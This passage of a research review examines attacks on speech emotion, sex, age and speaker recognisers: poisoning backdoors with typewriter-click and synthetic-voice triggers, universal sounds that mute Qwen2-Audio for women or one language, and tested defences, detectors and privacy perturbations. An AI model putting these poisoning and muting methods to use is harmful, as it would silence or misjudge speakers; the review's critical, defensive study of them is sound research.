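| CaFE (French) | 7 | 74.1% | 87.9% | 75.9% | 62.1% |
| CASIA (Mandarin) | 6 | 45.8% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 37.5% |
| JL Corpus (English) | 10 | 88.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% | 66.0% |

The average over the sixteen cells is 74%. The paper's averages for each corpus are up to 6 points higher than those calculated from its own table. The success rate counts every test recording that the recogniser labels "angry", including those that were angry to begin with. If the three emotions in the Arabic corpus were equally common, a perfect recogniser with no backdoor would already score 33%. This may partly explain why the Arabic corpus looks the most vulnerable.

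Huang, Xie and Zhang's results don't support their claim that the attack is effective at low poisoning ratios. Sixty per cent is most of the dataset, and they chart other shares only for the English corpus, where wav2vec 2.0 needed about 40% poisoning to reach 80% success and data2vec needed about 50%. In a balanced corpus with ten emotions, relabelling a random 40% of the recordings would raise the share marked "angry" from 10% to 46%, which anyone who counted the labels would notice. Relabelling 10%, the smallest share tested, would still nearly double it to 19%. At 100%, success exceeded 90% for all four encoders, but every training recording then carried the same label, and clean accuracy fell to between 22% and 29%.

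Their worked example raises another doubt. For wav2vec 2.0 on the French corpus, adding the trigger cut the poisoned model's average accuracy across the seven emotions to 2.0%. If the trigger had made the model label every recording "angry", the angry recordings would still have been correct and the average would have been at least 14%. At 2.0%, no more than 14% of the angry recordings can have been labelled correctly. The wrong answers were spread over several emotions. In this example the trigger disrupted the recogniser without giving the attacker much control over it, which is hard to reconcile with the 75.9% in the table.

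The paper does not test three of its broader claims. It calls the trigger imperceptible but reports neither its loudness nor a listening test, and a second voice lasting 0.3 seconds in a three-second recording could well be audible. It argues that speech synthesis makes such attacks much easier but does not compare its trigger with any other kind. It also describes self-supervised encoders as particularly susceptible, but all four of its models use one.

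### An earlier backdoor for emotion, sex and age

Huang, Xie and Zhang also present their work as the first systematic study of poisoning-based backdoors in speech emotion recognition. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025), which they cite in an earlier version, gives reason to doubt that claim. Two other earlier attacks that involve emotion, EmoBack and SPBA, do not contradict it, because they use the emotion in a voice as the trigger and attack other tasks. Huang, Xie and Zhang's paper is still new in its use of dedicated emotion recognisers and several languages, and of synthetic speech as the trigger.

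Fortier and colleagues poisoned a small speech language model that reports a speaker's words, emotion, sex and age. They poisoned 7.5% of the training data, using as the trigger a 220-millisecond typewriter click, as loud as the speech, at a random point in the recording. They tested four encoders. With WavLM, the click produced each of the attacker's chosen answers, "angry", "female" and age 25, about 94% of the time. With wav2vec 2.0, the most resistant encoder, the rates were 74% for emotion, 75% for sex and 52% for age. The click is easy to hear, but few people would find it suspicious on a call from an office.

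The age attack is one of the few that target a numerical estimate of a speaker trait. Because it tampers with the model to produce one fixed answer, it doesn't show how far a perturbation could shift an untampered model's estimate.

Fortier and colleagues needed only one click to change the predicted emotion, sex or age. To replace a transcript, they had to repeat the click throughout the recording, because each click affected only the nearby words. Repeating it in the emotion attack lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points. Attacks on models that have already been trained show the same difference between labels and transcripts.

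They then tested whether a shared encoder could carry backdoors into a new system. They froze the encoder from a poisoned system and trained the other components around it on clean data, as a developer might after downloading an encoder from a stranger. The backdoors for transcription, sex and age disappeared, but the one for emotion still worked 63.5% of the time. When they reused the poisoned connecting module or language model instead, the emotion backdoor worked 17% to 19% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among six emotions.

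Fortier and colleagues suggest that emotion is different because its labels are less certain. Clean training data clearly contradicts the label "female" for a man's voice, but a frightened voice could pass for an angry one, so the poisoned association can survive. Their emotion recognisers were right only about 60% of the time on clean speech, which fits this explanation. Keeping the encoder clean didn't help much either. Attacks that poisoned only the other two components still succeeded 91.0% of the time on emotion.

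### When the speaker's voice is the trigger

In EmoBack, the attacker chooses an emotion, such as sadness, and a target speaker. They delete the target's own sad recordings and relabel other people's sad recordings with the target's name. A speaker identifier trained on this data learns to identify anyone who sounds sad as the target, without the attacker adding any sound. Schoof and colleagues imagine a suspect on a monitored phone line who talks in a sad voice so that the police system logs the call under an innocent person's name.

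The tests covered three speaker recognisers and used acted speech in English and Mandarin. The attack's success rate reached 98.9% for neutral Mandarin speech, though that dataset has only ten speakers. The attack did worse on a dataset with 24 speakers but far fewer recordings. It also did worse with 5% of the data poisoned than with 10%, and its success rate fell to 45.2% in one case. Accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 86.4% or higher for every recogniser and dataset.

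The clean accuracy overstates how well the attack would stay hidden in use. Schoof and colleagues removed recordings with the trigger emotion until only the desired share was left, so the clean test apparently contains none of them. With a sad trigger, the system would misidentify every innocent caller who sounded sad, and someone would soon ask why. A neutral trigger would cause even more errors, since most people speak neutrally most of the time.

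Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *SPBA*, planted several triggers in the same model, targeting systems that spot keywords or verify speakers. They used a speech language model to synthesise poisoned recordings in a particular male or female voice, or in an angry, sad or happy tone. Adding triggers normally requires more poisoned data or leaves less for each trigger. To avoid this, they changed the victim model's training, reweighting the gradients of the normal task and the backdoor tasks at each step so that none dominates. With three or five triggers, the attack achieved success rates above 99% using 300 to 500 poisoned recordings in total. Without the reweighting, it needed 750 to 1,500 recordings and success rates were between 96% and 99%.

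Ten listeners rated the poisoned recordings 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.12 for real speech, so the synthetic triggers sounded reasonably natural. However, Yao and colleagues' method requires the attacker to change the training procedure, which takes far more access than adding poisoned files to a dataset. It therefore suits a dishonest company that trains models for others.

### A sound that silences only women

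A finished model can also fail for one group of speakers without any poisoning. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) computed a 3.2-second sound to play before the speech. In the simplest version, the sound makes Qwen2-Audio end its answer before writing anything. This worked on at least 99.9% of recordings from the corpus used to develop the sound.

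The selective version trains the sound on two groups at once. Let g(x) be 1 if a woman is speaking and 0 if a man is. The desired output is:

- nothing, if g(x) = 1
- the model's usual transcript, if g(x) = 0

Ma and colleagues made similar sounds that were designed to mute only men's speech or only speech in a chosen language. The last column of the table gives the error rate for the group that the attack was meant to spare, measured in characters for Chinese and in words for everything else.

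| Group to mute | Recordings muted in that group | Error rate for the spared group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 92.2% | Men: 5.9% to 19.4% |
| Men | 71.2% | Women: 4.5% to 6.6% |
| English | 85.4% | French: 10.3% to 12.6% |
| French | 62.1% | English: 5.6% to 19.0% |
| English | 85.4% | Chinese: 9.9% to 10.3% |
| Chinese | 92.6% | English: 5.6% to 14.9% |

The sound meant to mute only women also muted 14.7% of the men. But the attacker can use the same sound every time and doesn't have to know who will speak.

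Ma and colleagues' attack works only if Qwen2-Audio represents the speaker's sex correctly, whereas Gong and Poellabauer wanted the system to label a woman as a man. The sound that Ma and colleagues use carries no information about the speaker, so whether the attack takes effect has to depend on how the model processes the voice. Their results support this. When they asked the unattacked model for each speaker's sex, the recordings it most confidently called male kept the most text under the attack on women. A model that is better at telling the sexes apart may therefore be easier to attack in this way.

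EmoBack and SPBA also use a trait as the condition, but they have to train the model to make the connection, whereas Ma and colleagues exploit what the model already represents. They needed full access to the model's parameters to compute the sound. Whether a sound made on an open model would work selectively on a closed one remains to be tested.

### Can they be made to misjudge the speaker?

No test published in 2026 appears to have used adversarial audio to make a speech language model misjudge a speaker's emotion, sex, age or accent. The closest is *SARA* (2026), which attacks audio language models that judge whether a voice is real or fake, and examines the reasoning those models give. In one test, with voices from a profile labelled "American Female", the attack on Google's gemma-3n-E4B succeeded every time, but the model's reasoning scored 95.3% for coherence. The explanations would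 therefore have given users little help in spotting wrong answers.

A study by Ma and colleagues addresses this question only incidentally. They had trained a sound to make Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech regardless of what the user asked for, and then tried it with a request to identify the speaker's sex. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 60.8%, in many cases because the model transcribed the speaker's words instead of answering the question. A second sound, trained on the model's own transcripts instead of human ones, left accuracy at 90.7%.

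A proper test would have to separate these outcomes and count only answers that name the wrong trait. It would also have to control for what the speaker says. If a woman says that her dog has just died, a language model can call her sad from the words alone, and a perturbation that disguises her tone of voice may make no difference. Recordings of actors speaking the same sentence in several emotions would avoid this problem. Fortier and colleagues used such a corpus, with 91 actors and twelve sentences, for their backdoor attack on emotion recognition.

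## Which defences have been tested, and do they hold?

Developers can train a model on attacked recordings, clean each recording before the model receives it, or reject recordings that look tampered with. Each approach has reduced errors in at least one experiment, but mostly against attackers who didn't account for the defence. Recent work focuses on speaker verification and fake audio, while the main experiments on emotion date from 2018 and 2020.

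### Training on attacked speech

Adversarial training is an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L the most for the current weights θ. The developer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training recordings x and their labels y.

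Suppose a training step uses the sad voicemail, and the network gives "sad" a probability of 0.8. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or 0.22. The software computes a perturbation and adds it to a copy of the voicemail, which lowers the probability of "sad" to 0.1 and raises the loss to 2.30. The software then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of the two losses, which is 1.26. The attacked copy accounts for about nine-tenths of the total, so the adjustment mostly teaches the network to call that copy sad. Because the weights have changed, the software has to compute a new perturbation at the next step.

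Nobody can find the exact worst-case change to an input for a deep network, so developers train the network against a particular attack instead. The network learns to withstand that attack, but a stronger one may still succeed. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that defences based on retraining are often tied to the attacks used in training.

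In *Generating and protecting against adversarial attacks for deep speech-based emotion recognition models*, Ren, Baird and colleagues (2020) tried adversarial training on the three convolutional networks their group also used in its lifelong-learning attack. They applied the fast gradient sign method to log-Mel spectrograms from DEMoS. In their printed example, the attack changed the network's label for a clip from angry, with 87% confidence, to happy, with 96% confidence. Unweighted average recall was about 80% without an attack and fell steadily as the perturbation size, ε, grew to 0.10. Facchinetti and colleagues report a low of 20%, not far above the 14% expected from guessing.

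The ordinary version of the defence averages the clean and attacked losses, as in the voicemail example. The similarity-based version also penalises any difference between the network's internal descriptions of the two copies:

0.4 · L(x) + 0.4 · L(x′) + 0.2 · ‖v − v′‖₂

Here x′ is the attacked copy of x, and v and v′ are the vectors that the last hidden layer produces for x and x′. The table gives recall on the test set at the smallest and largest ε.

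| Network | ε | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Similarity-based: clean | Similarity-based: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-4 | 0.02 | 85.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| CNN-4 | 0.10 | 88.0% | 57.0% | 75.2% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 81.7% | 77.4% | 79.8% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.10 | 84.5% | 67.8% | 73.4% | 49.8% |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 84.7% | 80.6% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 87.0% | 71.6% | 83.3% | 76.9% |

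Ordinary adversarial training recovered most of the lost recall and improved recall on clean speech for every network and every ε. The best model scored 86.7% on clean speech, compared with 83.3% for training on copies with random noise. The similarity-based version did better than ordinary adversarial training under attack in 11 of the 15 combinations of network and ε, but worse on clean speech in all 15. Its results also varied erratically with ε. VGG-16 under attack scored 81.5% at ε = 0.06, 55.0% at 0.08 and 76.9% at 0.10, so a gap of a few points between the two versions is weak evidence that one is better.

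These results probably overstate how well the defence works. Ren and colleagues tested only a single-step attack, and research on images has found that networks trained against such an attack can learn to misdirect its one step while remaining vulnerable to attacks that take many steps. They also don't state whether they recomputed the test attacks for each defended network. If they reused perturbations made for the undefended networks, the table measures resistance to transferred attacks, which are weaker.

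Two later studies of emotion recognition extended this work. *Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) combined adversarial training with randomisation in a system that learns from many users without pooling their recordings. It trained and tested on the same speakers, an easier test than that of Ren and colleagues, who used different speakers for each. *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-Corpus Setting* (Latif, Rana and colleagues, 2020) proposed a deeper network. But depth alone is not a dependable defence, since ResNet-50 had the most layers of the three networks on DEMoS and did worst overall. For speech disorders, Sheikh and colleagues report that adversarial training was ineffective.

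### Café noise and three remedies

In *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (2018), Latif, Rana and Qadir compared adversarial training with two alternatives. Their attack added noise from a café, a meeting or a station, at up to twice the level of the background noise already in the recording. They didn't compute this noise to mislead the model, so the experiment is closer to a test of robustness to ordinary noise, though they call it the first black-box attack on emotion recognition.

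The attack targeted a recurrent network that used hand-designed acoustic features to sort speech into positive and negative emotions. At the attack's loudest setting, the network's error rate rose from 31.7% to 56.9% on FAU-AIBO, a corpus of children talking to a robot dog, and from 43.6% to 66.9% on IEMOCAP. Five listeners could not tell 91% of the altered FAU-AIBO clips and 96% of the altered IEMOCAP clips from the originals.

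Error rates well above 50% are puzzling. If the noise had only hidden the emotion, or pushed every clip towards the same label, the average error over the two classes would have been 50%. For the error to be higher, the noise has to reverse more labels than it leaves unchanged, and Latif, Rana and Qadir don't explain how café noise could do that.

The first alternative was to add random noise to the training data. The second was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. One is trained to turn the features of a noisy recording into clean ones, and the other to distinguish that output from the features of clean recordings. After training, the first network cleans each recording's features before the emotion recogniser uses them.

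| Corpus | Added noise | Error before and after training with random noise | Error before and after GAN clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAU-AIBO | Café | 56.9% to 54.0% | 68.8% to 38.3% |
| FAU-AIBO | Meeting | 52.6% to 49.2% | 62.6% to 36.0% |
| FAU-AIBO | Station | 53.6% to 48.5% | 66.9% to 35.1% |
| IEMOCAP | Café | 64.6% to 56.7% | 65.9% to 49.2% |
| IEMOCAP | Meeting | 63.9% to 52.6% | 67.7% to 48.2% |
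| IEMOCAP | Station | 66.9% to 60.9% | 69.9% to 46.2% |

Latif, Rana and Qadir chart the results of adversarial training without giving the figures, but Facchinetti and colleagues put the reduction in errors at about 10 percentage points. The GAN did best, but its advantage is hard to measure because the error rates before any defence, which should be the same in both columns, differ by 10 to 13 points on FAU-AIBO. The GAN was also trained on the same three noises used in the attack. On IEMOCAP, the recogniser was still wrong 46% to 49% of the time after the GAN cleaned the audio, though it had not done much better on clean speech.

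### Cleaning the recording first

Developers can protect a model without retraining it by cleaning up the audio it receives, which researchers call purification. The simplest methods filter, smooth or compress the sound to try to destroy the perturbation, which depends on small, precise changes. *De-AntiFake* (2025), which examines whether purification can remove protective perturbations from speech, describes these methods as easy to use but not effective. Stronger methods rebuild the speech with a generative model. For instance, a neural codec compresses the recording into a code and reconstructs the sound from it, which can remove the perturbation.

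A diffusion purifier first drowns the perturbation in random noise and then removes the noise. The first stage computes:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · e

Here e is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a is a number slightly below 1. If a is 0.9999, the added noise has a typical size of 0.01, which is five times the size of a perturbation that moves each sample by 0.002. In the second stage, a network trained on clean speech removes the noise in small steps, and ideally removes the perturbation too.

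Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, attacked a speaker verifier with a 50-step gradient method and cleaned the recordings with AudioPure, an existing diffusion purifier that adds noise and then removes it. Leaving out the removal stage barely changed the error rate, so most of the protection came from the added noise. They therefore trained a small network to produce noise suited to each recording, so that the verifier would match both the clean and the attacked version to the genuine speaker. The network cleans ten seconds of speech in about 0.14 seconds.

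Bai and colleagues report that this defence protected four verifiers, even against attackers who knew about it, while preserving performance on normal speech. This is the best recent evidence for purification, but it concerns identity. Bai and colleagues describe AudioPure as a defence for emotion classification, but *De-AntiFake* and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* both describe tests of it on spoken commands, so it shouldn't count as evidence about emotion.

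### The cleaner can be attacked too

A clean-up network adds another model for an attacker to exploit. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four openly available speech denoisers with full knowledge of each. They looked for perturbations that made the output as unintelligible as possible while staying 12 decibels below the level at which a model of human hearing predicts people would notice them. Each attack took about an hour of computation.

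Attacks could make all four denoisers output gibberish, though one less reliably, even from recordings with almost no background noise. In listening tests on the other three, fifteen audio researchers transcribed almost none of the words in the attacked output. When asked which of two clips matched a third, they told attacked input from clean input 59% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. However, a perturbation made for one denoiser failed against others, and the study found no inaudible universal perturbation that did more than slight damage.

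It is less clear how well an attacker can choose the output. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann report that they made denoisers produce speech with an entirely different meaning. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to insert chosen sentences, but these were barely audible even though automatic measures indicated success. Both studies targeted the words, so they do not show whether a perturbation could make a denoiser turn a sad voice into a cheerful one. Makarov and colleagues also found that diffusion models resist these attacks when they use fresh randomness each time they process a recording.

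### Spotting attacked recordings

Many detectors compare the speaker recogniser's score before and after purification, and treat a large change as a sign of attack. Others learn to recognise the perturbation itself. *AdvEst* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) estimated the perturbation by subtracting a purified recording from the original, and correctly identified 96% of the time which of several known attacks had produced it. The method was also tested on detecting types of attack missing from the training data. The equal error rate, at which false alarms and misses are equally common, was 9% when every recording was known to be attacked. With genuine speech included, it was 38%, compared with 50% for guessing.

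In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), Wang, Lei and colleagues assembled about 630,000 attacked clips, nearly 800 hours of audio. They played most of them through one of three loudspeakers to one of three phones, 30 centimetres away in a soundproof studio. White-box attacks on one verifier, ECAPA-TDNN, still succeeded every time after playback. Attacks on another, RawNet3, succeeded 33.5% of the time, and 66.9% when the team simulated the loudspeaker and phone while computing the perturbation.

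One detector is trained only on genuine speech. It turns each recording into vectors, fits small spheres around the vectors of genuine recordings, and flags whatever falls outside. This means it isn't tied to known attacks, but it can wrongly flag unfamiliar genuine speech. An early version trained on audiobooks flagged 65.7% of genuine YouTube clips. The final version, which was also trained on YouTube speech, flagged 19.9% of genuine YouTube clips and 2.6% of genuine audiobook clips, with an overall equal error rate of 11.2%. An earlier detector that compares scores before and after cleaning had an equal error rate of 19.8%.

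Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, ten of which are attacks. At these overall rates, the detector would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 1,130 genuine callers. The bank could use a flag to trigger a further check, but it could hardly reject every flagged caller.

The test may also partly measure how well the detector recognises playback instead of perturbations. About 93% of the attacked clips in the dataset had gone through a loudspeaker and a phone, while the genuine clips came straight from existing collections. In medicine, a detector that flags unfamiliar speech could flag genuine patients, because illness may make their voices differ from those in audiobooks.

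### Attackers who know about the defence

A fair test assumes that the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Suppose a clean-up step C processes the recording x before it reaches the classifier f. An attacker unaware of C looks for a perturbation δ that changes f(x + δ), while one who knows about C tries to change f(C(x + δ)) and can often compute gradients through both C and f. If C adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many samples of the noise, much as Xie and colleagues trained their perturbations on many simulated echoes.

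Loud background noise did not protect Amiri and Kodrasi's Parkinson's detector, because they added the noise before computing the perturbation. A defender has to add fresh noise that the attacker can't predict.

Unusable gradients can also make a weak defence look strong. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked four denoisers, and one resisted longest because its gradients grew beyond 10³⁰ and disrupted the attack's calculations. They consider this protection easy to overcome. Vanishing gradients had similarly obstructed Gong and Poellabauer until they computed their attack on a substitute model.

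Few studies have tested a defence against attacks computed with that defence in place. Bai and colleagues did, as did the 2026 work on hierarchical stabilisation, which covers emotion recognition. Amiri and Kodrasi recomputed their attacks after adversarial training. By contrast, Wang and colleagues didn't attack their detector, Joshi and colleagues computed their attacks against the speaker identifier alone, and Latif, Rana and Qadir used café noise that didn't depend on the model. Schwarzer and colleagues found that adding white noise partly protected denoisers, at levels that also harmed normal performance. They expect that an attacker who knew about the noise could get round it.

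### What cleaning may take away

A purifier built for one task can make another less accurate. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* warns that cleaning audio in a way that helps speech recognition may remove the evidence needed to detect fake speech. The same risk applies to detecting emotion and illness. Breathiness is partly noise, so a denoiser may remove it, and a method that rebuilds the waveform from a coarse spectrogram has to estimate fine variations in pitch. Bai and colleagues train their purifier to preserve the features the verifier uses to recognise a speaker, but the training does not specifically target tremor.

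None of these studies measured the loss of breathiness, tremor or pitch detail. They report intelligibility, sound quality or accuracy on their own task, and a recording that has lost a symptom can still score well on all three. Gong and Poellabauer's test shows how severe the loss can be. Listeners could barely tell men from women in speech rebuilt from MFCCs, though modern purifiers discard far less. A simple, direct test would be to clean unattacked recordings of patients and compare the acoustic measurements and the detector's accuracy before and after.

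### Could a defence come with a proof?

Schwarzer and colleagues list randomised smoothing among the existing defences for audio. It can provide a certified guarantee, meaning a proof that no perturbation below a certain size will change the answer. The system makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and returns the most common label. If that label comes up with probability p, the answer is safe from any perturbation whose Euclidean size is below:

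r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

For long recordings, the guarantee covers only small changes per sample. For example, a six-second clip might have 96,000 samples and a root-mean-square value of 0.1. Adding noise 20 decibels below the speech makes σ 0.01, and if the winning label comes up 99% of the time, r is about 0.023. That allows a change of 0.000075 per sample if the change is spread evenly over the clip, or about 62 decibels below the speech. The perturbations that defeated the Parkinson's detectors, at 60 decibels below, would fall just outside the guarantee. To cover a change of 0.002 per sample at the same p, the noise would have to be more than 8 decibels louder than the speech, and the classifier would still have to find the same emotion in 99% of the noisy copies.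 None of the defences tested on emotion or health models has such a proof.

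## Can speakers use the same perturbations to avoid being analysed?

Speakers can use adversarial perturbations to hide their identity, and probably their emotion, from a model they know. But the protection is weaker, and sometimes almost absent, against other models and anyone who tries to remove the perturbations.

When speakers perturb their own voices to avoid being analysed, the adversary is whoever wants to infer something from the voice, such as an advertiser, an employer or the company behind a voice assistant. The adversary can try to remove the perturbation with the same filters and purifiers that protect a model from attack.

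### Three demands at once

A protective perturbation δ has to hide the attribute, keep the words intelligible and work against models the speaker has never seen. If t(x) is the transcript of recording x and G is the set of models that an analyst might use, the speaker needs:

t(x + δ) = t(x), and g(x + δ) reveals nothing about the attribute, for every g in G

An attacker usually needs only to make one model give a wrong answer, but wrong answers are not enough to hide an attribute. If a perturbation turned every "sad" into "happy", an analyst who knew this could swap the labels back. The ideal for speaker verification is therefore an equal error rate of 50%, where the system does no better than guessing. A rate above 50% is worse for the speaker because the analyst can reverse the decisions.

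Hiding the attribute can also make the words harder to transcribe. *Emotionless* (2019) describes converting emotional speech to a neutral style before sending it to a voice assistant. Emotion recognition accuracy fell by 96%, but the average word error rate was 35%, which would make most assistants frustrating to use.

### Pitch and tempo sliders

In *Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses*, Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues (2025) changed the pitch and tempo of acted speech with Up Tempo, a phone app with over a million Android downloads. The adversaries were a small convolutional network that had recognised emotions with 97% accuracy on test data, and GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from OpenAI.

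The researchers applied irregular settings to clips from five actors in three datasets. They also tried a regular grid of pitch and tempo values on one actress's neutral and sad speech. They conclude that the models consistently failed to infer the emotion, but their reported results are more mixed. In the 160 clips with irregular settings, the convolutional network still gave the original emotion 42 times (26%) and GPT-4o gave it 28 times (18%). Random guessing among six to eight emotions would be right about 12% to 17% of the time.

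The convolutional network clearly did much worse on altered speech than on unaltered speech. We can't tell whether GPT-4o did too, because Soumik and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the original clips. The data may also contain a copying error, because one actor's six results for happy clips exactly match the six for neutral clips, including the pitch and tempo settings.

Many of the changes were large. If the app's pitch units are semitones, a shift of eight raises a 200-hertz voice to about 317 hertz. Soumik and colleagues say such changes can make a friendly voice convey anger or disgust, so a person on the call might misjudge the speaker's mood too. This makes the method closer to a disguise than to an adversarial perturbation. The researchers did not test whether the words remained intelligible.

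An analyst could probably adapt by training a recogniser on copies of speech with altered speed or pitch, as Facchinetti and colleagues did. The errors also followed patterns. In women's speech, for example, raising both pitch and tempo often changed the label from "angry" to "fear", and an analyst who knew this could correct for it. Soumik and colleagues leave reversing the changes to future work.

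### Evolving a sound for the living room

DARE-GP, by Testa and colleagues, uses genetic programming to create perturbations against emotion recognition. Soumik and colleagues say it is meant to protect people from unauthorised emotion recognition in smart speakers such as Amazon Echo and Google Home.

Genetic programming, like the few-pixel attack on spectrograms, repeatedly combines the best candidates in a population, so it needs only a model's outputs. For a protective sound, the best candidates would be those that cause wrong emotion labels but leave the transcript unchanged.

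A user could play a sound prepared in advance near the smart speaker while someone talks, without altering the device. Echoes and timing problems would affect this sound as they do an over-the-air attack. The company could also replace the emotion recogniser on its servers without the user knowing, and the old sound might not work on the new model.

### Moving many voices towards one invented speaker

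Research on hiding identity has produced more detailed measurements. In *Any-to-any Speaker Attribute Perturbation for Asynchronous Voice Anonymization*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to change the identity that a machine extracts while keeping the voice recognisable to people.

One way to hide a speaker's identity is to perturb each recording so that its speaker embedding moves away from the original. But this may move all of one person's recordings in a similar direction, so an analyst can still link them to each other. Moving everyone's embeddings towards the same real person solves this but makes that person appear to be the speaker of other people's recordings. Chen and colleagues instead moved them towards an invented speaker, whose embedding is the average of the perturbed embeddings in each small batch of training recordings.

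Their network adds a perturbation to the recording's spectrum and converts the result back to sound. It learns by minimising:

L = 0.5 · L_sound + 0.15 · cos(z, z̃) − 0.35 · cos(z̃, μ)

L_sound falls as the altered speech becomes more similar to the original in its acoustic features. z and z̃ are the embeddings before and after the change, and μ is the batch average of the altered embeddings. The second term moves the recording away from its speaker, and the third moves it towards the invented speaker. Training averages each term over the batch.

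Chen and colleagues computed the perturbations against ECAPA-TDNN and tested them on that model and four others. The table gives equal error rates.

| Speaker model | Unprotected speech | Protected speech compared with original speech | Protected speech compared with protected speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.5% | 46.8% | 38.9% |
| xi-vector | 2.1% | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| CAM++ | 6.2% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
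| ResNet34 | 1.8% | 16.2% | 19.5% |
| ResNet100 | 0.6% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

The perturbation came close to the 50% ideal against the known model when the analyst had original speech for comparison. It also transferred well to xi-vector, whose encoder has the same structure as ECAPA-TDNN. But the strongest model, ResNet100, was still correct about 93% of the time.

The invented speaker did help. Without the third term, the equal error rate between protected recordings was only 21.8%, while the rate against original speech rose to 71.5%. Chen and colleagues count that rise as better protection, but an analyst who noticed it could reverse every decision and be wrong only 28.5% of the time.

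Fifteen listeners hardly noticed any change in the speaker's voice. They rated the similarity of protected and original speech at about 4.28 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for an original paired with itself, though the test used only ten utterances. But the perturbation increased transcription errors about as much as Chen and colleagues' gradient attacks did.

Simple processing removed much of the protection. Rounding the samples to coarser values lowered ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate on protected speech from 46.8% to 7.6%. This made the audio sound worse, but that may not matter to an analyst who only wants to identify the speaker.

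### Hiding the words but keeping the symptoms

Unlike a voice assistant, a dementia clinic may want the words hidden and the rhythm of the speech preserved. Kenne and colleagues designed a method for this purpose that is also meant to hide the speaker's identity. They tested it on 552 recordings of people describing a picture.

Kenne and colleagues wrote a false target transcript for each recording, replacing nouns and verbs but keeping hesitations and fillers. They then used projected gradient descent to alter the audio so that wav2vec 2.0's output moved towards that transcript. The method averages the perturbation over groups of five samples and adds these averages up over time, so the perturbation changes slowly. In a separate step, they trained an encoder to discard information about the speaker's identity and added noise to the 80% of its output values that contained the least information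 about pitch, loudness and pauses.

The F1 score for detecting dementia, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.83 to 0.79. The evidence that the method hides identity is much weaker. Speaker verification already had an equal error rate of 53% on the unprotected recordings, so a rate of 54% after protection is almost no evidence of an effect. In a separate test of speaker identification, the F1 score fell from 0.30 to 0.22 after protection, but elsewhere the paper gives the protected score as 0.0033.

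The perturbation was also loud, with about 15 times the power of the speech in the patients' recordings and between five and six times in those of healthy speakers. That difference could help a detector separate the groups without measuring any symptom, as background noise did for the Parkinson's detectors. An automatic measure suggested that the speech was still partly intelligible. Kenne and colleagues didn't test human listeners, though they treat Whisper's word error rate of 1.00 as protection against a human eavesdropper.

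Masking three frequency bands is simpler than the adversarial perturbation and did about as well. It gave a word error rate of 0.98, a speaker identification score of 0.00 and a dementia score of 0.77.

### Can an analyst take the perturbation off?

Some researchers want protection to be removable. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generation and Removal of Speaker Adversarial Perturbation for Voice-Privacy Protection*, imagine a speaker who wants the original recording back, or an investigator who needs to identify a criminal. They trained two networks together. The generator produces a noise n and a mask m and adds their product, scaled by ε, to the recording. The remover receives only the protected recording x′ and estimates the reverse of the noise, n′, and the same mask, m′:

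restored recording = x′ + ε · (n′ ⊗ m′)

For male speakers, protection raised the equal error rate from 1.2% to 18.6%, and removal brought it back to 1.2%. The word error rate rose from 4.1% to 6.9% with protection and returned to 4.1% after removal. Anyone who obtained a copy of the remover could therefore restore every recording protected with that generator.

*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined how much an analyst could do without the key. It compared this generator with an iterative gradient attack that computes a new perturbation for each recording. An analyst with no knowledge of the method could use only general tools, such as adding random noise. One with partial knowledge could use the protection method to make pairs of original and protected recordings, then train a denoiser on them. One with full knowledge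 had the remover that was trained together with the generator.

The table gives equal error rates for male speakers. The protector used the "known model" to compute the perturbation and had not used the "other model".

| What the analyst does | Gradient attack, known model | Gradient attack, other model | Generator, known model | Generator, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 18.0% | 18.6% | 12.2% |
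| Adds random noise | 13.0% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Trains a denoiser on pairs | 30.7% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Uses the matching remover | not applicable | not applicable | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Adding random noise to a perturbed recording recovered much of the speaker's identity, while a denoiser trained on ordinary background noise barely helped. Chen and colleagues conclude that an analyst with no knowledge of the perturbation cannot eliminate it. This is true if the aim is to restore the original waveform, since added noise moves the recording further from it, but the analyst only needs the identity.

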